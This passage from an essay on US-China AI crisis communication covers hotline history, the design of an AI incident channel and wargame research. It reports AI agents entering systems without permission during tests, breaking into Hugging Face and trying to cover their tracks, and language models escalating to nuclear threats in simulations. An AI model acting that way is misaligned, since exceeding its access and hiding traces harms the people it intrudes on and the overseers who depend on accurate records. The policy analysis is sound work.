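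Nobody found evidence that Russia changed votes on election day, but it may never have planned to. The 2016 message put the warning on record. It resembled Kosygin's threat more than Johnson's note about the *Liberty*, because Washington already believed that the interference was deliberate and was not using the link to correct a misunderstanding.

The United Nations opened a broader network in May 2024. Each government that joins its directory names a diplomat, a technical expert or both for other members to contact about a cyber incident. UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts respond. More than 100 countries have joined. The directory helps small states find the right person in a foreign capital, but participation is voluntary, and contacts are not required to provide useful information.

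### Calls that China did not answer

After American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats in Beijing struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, did not meet a senior Chinese diplomat until about 12 hours after the collision. China released the American crew after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission. Chinese media translated this as something closer to a formal apology. Arguments about blame had delayed the crew's release, which is a good reason to keep blame out of emergency messages.

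On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had acted irresponsibly and had not created the proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

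Beijing insisted that the wind had blown a civilian airship off course. In its view, taking the call would have helped Washington look responsible after overreacting. Some Chinese analysts also fear that hotlines encourage American risk-taking. Beijing had another objection when Li Shangfu succeeded Wei the following month, because Washington had kept Li under sanctions since 2018.

American officials believe Beijing withholds contact to punish Washington and make it worry about an accident. They also suspect that Chinese officers lack the authority to answer before their leaders have agreed on a position. Kurt Campbell, then Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that calls on existing hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

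Both American explanations are plausible. China's repeated suspensions of military talks support the first. The slow response in 2001 fits the second, since Chinese leaders could hardly have planned their silence about a collision they did not expect. The second problem is easier to solve. If the two governments agree beforehand that a duty officer may confirm receipt and pass on safety information, the officer can do so without committing the leadership to anything.

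The balloon crisis also shows the value of giving an early warning. Beijing gave its innocent explanation only after Washington had publicly disclosed the balloon. A warning sent as the balloon drifted towards Alaska would have been harder to dismiss as an excuse, though it would not have settled whether the balloon was spying.

### Designing an AI incident channel

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an AI warning system would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Its designers could use the Cold War record to work out the details.

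The trigger for a warning message should be something a duty officer can observe. "Loss of control" is a poor trigger because American and Chinese experts define it differently. A better rule would require a message when one country's AI system enters certain systems in the other country, such as those of hospitals, power companies or armed forces, without permission. Operators would also have to report an agent they cannot stop if it might reach the other country. As in the 1971 agreement, a government that finds signs of interference could ask about them before it knows who is responsible.

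Too many warnings would be as bad as too few. Suppose American companies discover 1,000 unauthorised entries into Chinese systems a year, ten of them dangerous. If Washington reported them all as urgent, Chinese officers would get almost three messages a day, and 99 per cent would require no action. The urgent line should carry only cases that threaten lives, involve military networks or are still going on. A monthly list could cover the rest.

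Companies would report to their own government, which would send the message through a centre staffed at all hours. The State Department's risk reduction centre already works this way, and China would have to name a counterpart. The duty officer should be able to send a first warning without a minister's approval.

Officials could send the first warning within an hour of confirming that the event meets the trigger, even if investigators know little, and send a fuller account within a day. If officials wait until they understand everything, the other side will probably have found the intruder and drawn its own conclusions.

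A standard form in both languages would have fields for which system the AI entered, when it did so, who operates the AI, whether it is still active and what the victim should do first. The sender would mark any guesses, and the form would state that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. The victim needs to know how the AI got in so that it can repair the flaw, but its government could use the same flaw against others. The sender could therefore tell the victim which machine to disconnect and give the technical details to the company that makes the software.

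AI can imitate a minister's voice, so authentication matters more than it did when the Washington-Moscow hotline was set up in 1963. For that hotline, each government made the code tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through the embassies. A modern channel could follow the same approach, using digital keys that officials exchange in person, equipment separate from ordinary networks, and daily test messages. The receiver could also call back on a second line. These measures would verify who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true.

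The receiving officer would confirm receipt at once, alert the victim and ask it to preserve its records. The two governments could also agree to ask each other questions through the channel before making a public accusation or retaliating, unless the damage was continuing, since neither would accept an absolute ban on responding.

Technical staff from both sides would review each serious case within about a month, and all cases once a year, as the navies do. They would ask whether the warning came in time and whether the trigger needs changing. The standing body that Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose would include such reviews.

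### What the September 2026 agreement leaves open

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, both governments published one sentence agreeing to set up a communication channel for incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. In November, Bessent said that either government would be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reported.

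| Step | A workable rule | Public terms by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Entry into listed kinds of system, or an agent nobody can stop | "Incidents" in the agreement, "serious" ones according to Bessent |
| Sender | A government centre on duty at all hours | Either government, with no office specified |
| Speed | First warning within an hour of confirmation | Swiftly, according to Bessent |
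| Contents | A standard form in both languages | Nothing |
| Authentication | Keys exchanged in person and a second line | Nothing |
| Receiver's response | Confirm receipt, alert the victim, ask questions | Nothing |
| Review | Within a month, and every year | Nothing, though the AI dialogue could do it |

The most important gap is the lack of an agreed trigger for warnings. A break-in at a hospital is certainly an AI incident, but officials could disagree about whether it is serious or affects national security. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

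It is also unclear how the AI channel relates to military channels. Xinhua reported that the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If an AI-controlled American drone strayed into Chinese airspace, officials would need to know whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both.

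The governments may have settled some of these points privately. But companies and hospitals also need to know what to report and to whom, so at least the trigger and the contact points should eventually be public.

### An AI model in a rival's hospital

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither case caused a military crisis, because the victims were a service in a country allied with the United States and a private company.

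Suppose instead that a model under test at an American company gets into the records of a hospital in Shanghai. The company's engineers notice and stop the model within ten minutes. They save its activity logs and call the American duty centre half an hour later. Within the hour, the centre tells its Chinese counterpart which server the model entered, when it did so and when the engineers stopped it. The centre adds that nobody yet knows whether the model changed any records. It advises the hospital to disconnect the server and check prescriptions against paper copies or backups, because a wrong dose could kill a patient before the investigation ends.

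The American officer can say that the company reported an accident. But the officer may not know about every secret American operation, so should not promise that no agency was involved until someone has checked. Chinese investigators would have reason to ask, because Washington lets private cyber firms strike foreign targets and a hospital that treats military officers would interest any intelligence service.

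They would then look for evidence that is hard to fake.

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests an attack | Could an attacker fake the innocent version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the warning | Before the hospital complains | Only after an accusation | Yes, but it would probably lose its access |
| Other victims | Unrelated systems, including American ones | Only Chinese hospitals or military sites | Yes, by breaking into more systems |
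| Conduct inside the network | Follows the task set in the test | Searches for officers' files or leaves a way back in | For a while |
| The company's records | Match the hospital's | Have gaps or contradictions | With difficulty, if the company deposited proof earlier |
| End of the activity | Everything stops when the company says it did | Some of it continues | Yes |

Erased traces would be weaker evidence of a human spy than investigators usually assume. Lim and Kok link to a report that the AI agents in the Hugging Face case also tried to cover their tracks.

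To make its records more convincing, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of the test plan before the test begins. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company would deposit the code with an organisation that both governments accept, then add fingerprints of the model's activity records every hour during the test. The codes reveal nothing about the test. After an accident, the company could show investigators the parts of the records that concern the hospital, and the investigators could confirm that nobody had rewritten those parts since.

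An intelligence agency could still register a sham test as cover for a real operation, but it would need the company's help and would have to make the sham consistent with everything the hospital saw. Even imperfect evidence can make waiting a better choice than retaliating, as in the earlier example of an intrusion into a missile-warning network.

### When the company finds out weeks later

A serious objection to this plan is that the company may not notice. Engineers who believe a test is sealed off from the internet have little reason to look for victims. Suppose the hospital finds the intruder on the third day, Beijing publicly accuses Washington on the tenth, and the company discovers its mistake on the fortieth. A one-hour deadline that starts when the company finds out would start too late to prevent the crisis.

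Companies could reduce the delay by setting an automatic alarm that goes off whenever a test connects to an outside system. Their governments could require them to report such an alarm before they know what caused it. These measures could still miss some incidents, because the alarm may be misconfigured along with the test.

The channel therefore has to carry questions from victims as well as warnings from operators. On the third day, the Chinese centre could send its American counterpart the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved. The American centre would ask the main AI companies to search their records for a match, which could take hours instead of weeks. Bessent has described only the warnings, in which a government reports an incident involving its own models. Lim and Kok also list the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap, and without the companies Washington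 would have no records to search.

Beijing might hesitate to ask, because asking would reveal that the hospital has been hacked and how quickly its staff noticed. It could reveal less by sending only times and network addresses. If the companies found a match in their records on the third day, both governments would have an explanation a week before the public accusation in this example. If the companies found nothing, Beijing would learn less, because the intruder could have been an open model running on rented computers, in which case no AI company would have a record of what it did.

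## Checking whether the two sides have understood each other

Two delegations can agree on a phrase such as "meaningful human control" while having different ideas of what it allows. The difference is hard to notice in a meeting, but it becomes clear when the two sides have to apply the phrase to a case they have not discussed.

Two sides can also understand each other without agreeing. Beijing may know exactly which intrusions Washington would punish and still think Washington is wrong to punish them. The danger is that a government wrongly expects its rival to tolerate an action. Officials can look for such mistakes by comparing the two sides' published accounts, having each side judge the same scenarios separately, and simulating a crisis.

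### Comparing the readouts

A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. To compare two readouts, an analyst lists the topics and notes where the accounts match, where they differ and where one omits something. The table does this for the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, using the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the translation of the Chinese account on the website Geopolitechs and the comparison in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

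| Topic | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Substance | An exchange on approaches to AI safety and risk management | An exchange of views |
| Complaint | China's "misuse of AI" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Each government reported its own complaint, so readers cannot tell whether either delegation answered the other's. At the start of the next meeting, American officials could ask which restrictions Beijing meant, and Chinese officials could ask which uses of AI Washington objected to.

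Details in one account of a meeting can also correct later claims about it. Critics blamed the failure in Geneva partly on China sending diplomats rather than technical experts. A diplomat, Yang Tao, did lead the delegation, but the White House statement lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants, so the delegation was at least not purely diplomatic.

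Governments write readouts partly for their own citizens, and may leave something out to avoid embarrassing the other side. Matching readouts can mislead too, because officials may have negotiated the wording without discussing what it covers. The American and Chinese accounts of the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons were almost identical, but experts from the two countries later described the commitment differently. Comparing readouts is therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for confirming that the two sides understood each other.

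### Judging the same scenarios

For the second check, the two sides write short scenarios about a redline they have discussed. Each side then decides, without seeing the other's answers, whether the act in each scenario crosses the line. The numbers below are invented.

| | Beijing: crossing | Beijing: no crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: crossing | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Washington: no crossing | 1 | 4 | 5 |
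| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The two sides gave the same answer in seven out of ten scenarios, a raw agreement of 70 per cent, but some of that could be chance. Washington marked 50 per cent of the scenarios as crossings, and Beijing marked 40 per cent. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said "crossing" 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4) and "no crossing" 30 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6), so they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time by chance alone.

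Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Raw agreement can be high when most scenarios are harmless. Suppose each side marks only one scenario in ten as a crossing, and they never mark the same one. They agree on 80 per cent of the scenarios but on none of the crossings. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

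With only ten scenarios, kappa is a rough guide. If Beijing changed its mind about one of the two scenarios that only Washington marked, kappa would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The three disputed scenarios are more useful than the score, because the delegations can use them as the agenda for their next meeting.

Suppose the two cases that only Washington marked were unused Chinese software in an American water utility and a Chinese AI agent that strayed into a satellite company's network before its operators stopped it. The case that only Beijing marked was an American team searching for intruders in the network of a country bordering China. The delegations could change one fact at a time to find the source of each dispute. If a prompt report from Beijing would remove Washington's objection to the agent, the two sides could settle that case with a notification rule. The water utility case would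 be harder to settle because the two sides disagree about whether access without damage is acceptable.

Each side should also predict the other's answers. If the Chinese delegates correctly predict that Washington would treat the unused software as crossing a redline, the dispute is about policy. If they predict the opposite, Beijing might approve such an operation without expecting a response.

A government may answer tactically, marking too many scenarios to frighten its rival or too few to keep its own options open. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on nuclear-policy questions with no correct answer, recommends some safeguards: repeating questions, shuffling the answer options, varying which country acts, and checking whether the options leave out answers that respondents would give. Varying the country would be especially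 useful here, because if a delegation objects to an intrusion by its rival but accepts the same intrusion by its own side, the two sides do not yet have a common rule.

### Playing through a crisis

Exercises can show what officials would do when they are short of time and information, which written answers do not. The two countries can hold a joint exercise, in which their teams respond to each other's moves, or a parallel one, in which each country plays the same scenario at home and they compare results afterwards. A parallel exercise discloses less about how each government makes decisions, but it cannot produce a misunderstanding between the teams during play. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommended both kinds of exercise for AI risks, according to aisafetychina.

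In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a danger that would make a good scenario. One country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what happened.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis played by AI models, and the organisers of a US-Chinese exercise could borrow two of its features. Payne recorded what each player announced separately from what it did. He also occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew that this was an accident. In the US-Chinese exercise, each team could write down what it meant by a move, and the other team could write down how it interpreted it. Comparing the notes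 would show where one team had misunderstood the other.

The duty officers who would staff the real incident channel should take part in the exercises, to test whether they can confirm receipt of a warning without waiting for their leaders. The two governments should announce each exercise beforehand, because others could mistake it for a real operation. NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 coincided with a Soviet air alert.

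American and Chinese experts have held exercises on AI accidents. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one involving two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. An algorithm's mistake caused one country's weapon to hit the other's plane and kill the pilot, and the country that owned the weapon had to show that it had not meant to attack. The participants quickly saw that neither the United States nor China would believe such an explanation during a tense period.

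A former senior US official who took part called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", because it persuaded them that general principles were not enough. The group then drafted standards for investigating accidents, since neither country was likely to let the other lead an investigation into its weapons. One proposed aim was to reassure the other country that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

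This account comes from an American participant, so the Chinese experts may remember the lesson differently. The event it describes was Track 2, like the Brookings-Tsinghua exercise of February 2025. Private experts at such events can find problems, but they cannot show how quickly a ministry would answer.

### How players have read cyber and AI moves

Real cyber operations between rivals have rarely escalated, but almost none of the known cases involved nuclear command networks. Wargames provide some evidence about cases that do. In the largest study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival.

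The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could temporarily stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, told others that the rival had such a weapon, did both for a third group, and did neither for the rest. In the first scenario, the rival took over a disputed border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nuclear weapons were used by 21 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable to one, and by 11 per cent of those that had it and were vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Many experts had expected vulnerable states to strike first out of fear, but players on teams that were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon often said that this had made them more careful. Overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. Just over 30 per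 cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

Many players who attacked the rival's nuclear command network thought the attack was less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert. But one vulnerable team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command network. If these teams had played each other, the attack could have started a nuclear war. In a scenario test, both sides should therefore answer questions about this kind of attack, first as the attacker and then as the victim.

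The study has limits. The teams had no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and around one in six had nuclear expertise. Nuclear weapons appeared in 9 per cent of games in the second scenario, or about ten teams at most. A later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger also depends on how a command network is built, because highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

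In early 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS ran crisis games for people with at least ten years of national security experience, and varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. They advised the US president on whether and how to use a new AI weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Whether China seemed to want escalation affected the experts' choices, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect. In a similar real crisis, Beijing's first messages might matter more to American advisers than technical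 facts about the weapon.

### AI models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of players in the same crisis. Each model chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices barely changed when the simulated players were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths". These models are now obsolete, but newer ones have raised similar concerns.

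In Payne's study, three newer models played 21 games against each other. Their actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time, and no model made a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became far more aggressive when it faced defeat by a fixed date.

Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios, with variations, to eight American and Chinese models and asked each question five times. In escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 per cent of answers involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, so a result from one game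 may not hold in another.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats much more than restraint. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that models in their game avoided war until one side was given the explicit goal of winning the dispute. They acknowledge that their few runs of the game cannot settle the question.

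Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models can teach us about the models but little about human leaders. League and Dawson agree, but think the models are worth studying because leaders may soon take advice from them. Neither view supports substituting a model for the rival. A model playing China might help Americans prepare for talks, but only Chinese officials can show whether they have understood an American warning.

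Games with human players are more relevant to real leaders. They still cannot predict how often a leader would make a particular choice, because nobody dies in a game and, as League and Dawson note, games encourage players to act. But if experienced people misread a move in a game, real officials could plausibly misread it too. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion after a game essential because players can explain their reasoning.

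### Signs that a dialogue is working

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the new US-Chinese AI talks as confidence-building measures, so their success depends on whether each side's behaviour becomes easier for the other to interpret. Outsiders can look for several signs of this.

| What to watch | The dialogue is working | It is not working | How the sign can mislead |
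|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | An officer confirms receipt at once, even in a crisis | Calls go unanswered, or every reply waits for the leadership | Officers may answer test calls but not real ones |
| Notices | A government reports its own accident before the victim complains | It admits accidents only after an accusation | It may report minor accidents and hide serious ones |
| Terms | Agreed definitions appear in military manuals and orders | They appear only in joint statements | Forces may ignore their own manuals |
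| Meetings | The next session takes place despite a serious dispute | One side suspends talks to punish the other | Talks may continue without covering anything important |

Calls and notices are the strongest evidence because they require a government to do something it might prefer to avoid. China's refusal to take the American defence secretary's call about the balloon in February 2023 was a clear failure. Official language is weaker evidence. AsiaOne cites Lora Saalman of the research institute SIPRI, who considers human control of nuclear decisions an important point of US-Chinese agreement but also sees signs that both countries are putting more AI into nuclear-related systems.

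Before the session planned for November 2026, two American specialists, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings, hoped for a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Both would be useful, but this is a lower standard than mutual understanding, since a government can set them up without learning anything about its rival. Chan also suggested starting with incidents that are already public. Each side could write its own assessment of the break-in at Hugging Face and compare it with the other's, which would test their understanding without exposing secrets.

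One disappointing meeting is weak evidence that the talks are failing. In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass describes progress in the Track 2 dialogue as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved it forward sharply. The two governments could repeat the scenario test every year, with new scenarios so that delegates can't rely on remembering the expected answers. If each side still mispredicted the other's answers after several rounds, the talks would be failing, even if both governments called them constructive in every readout.
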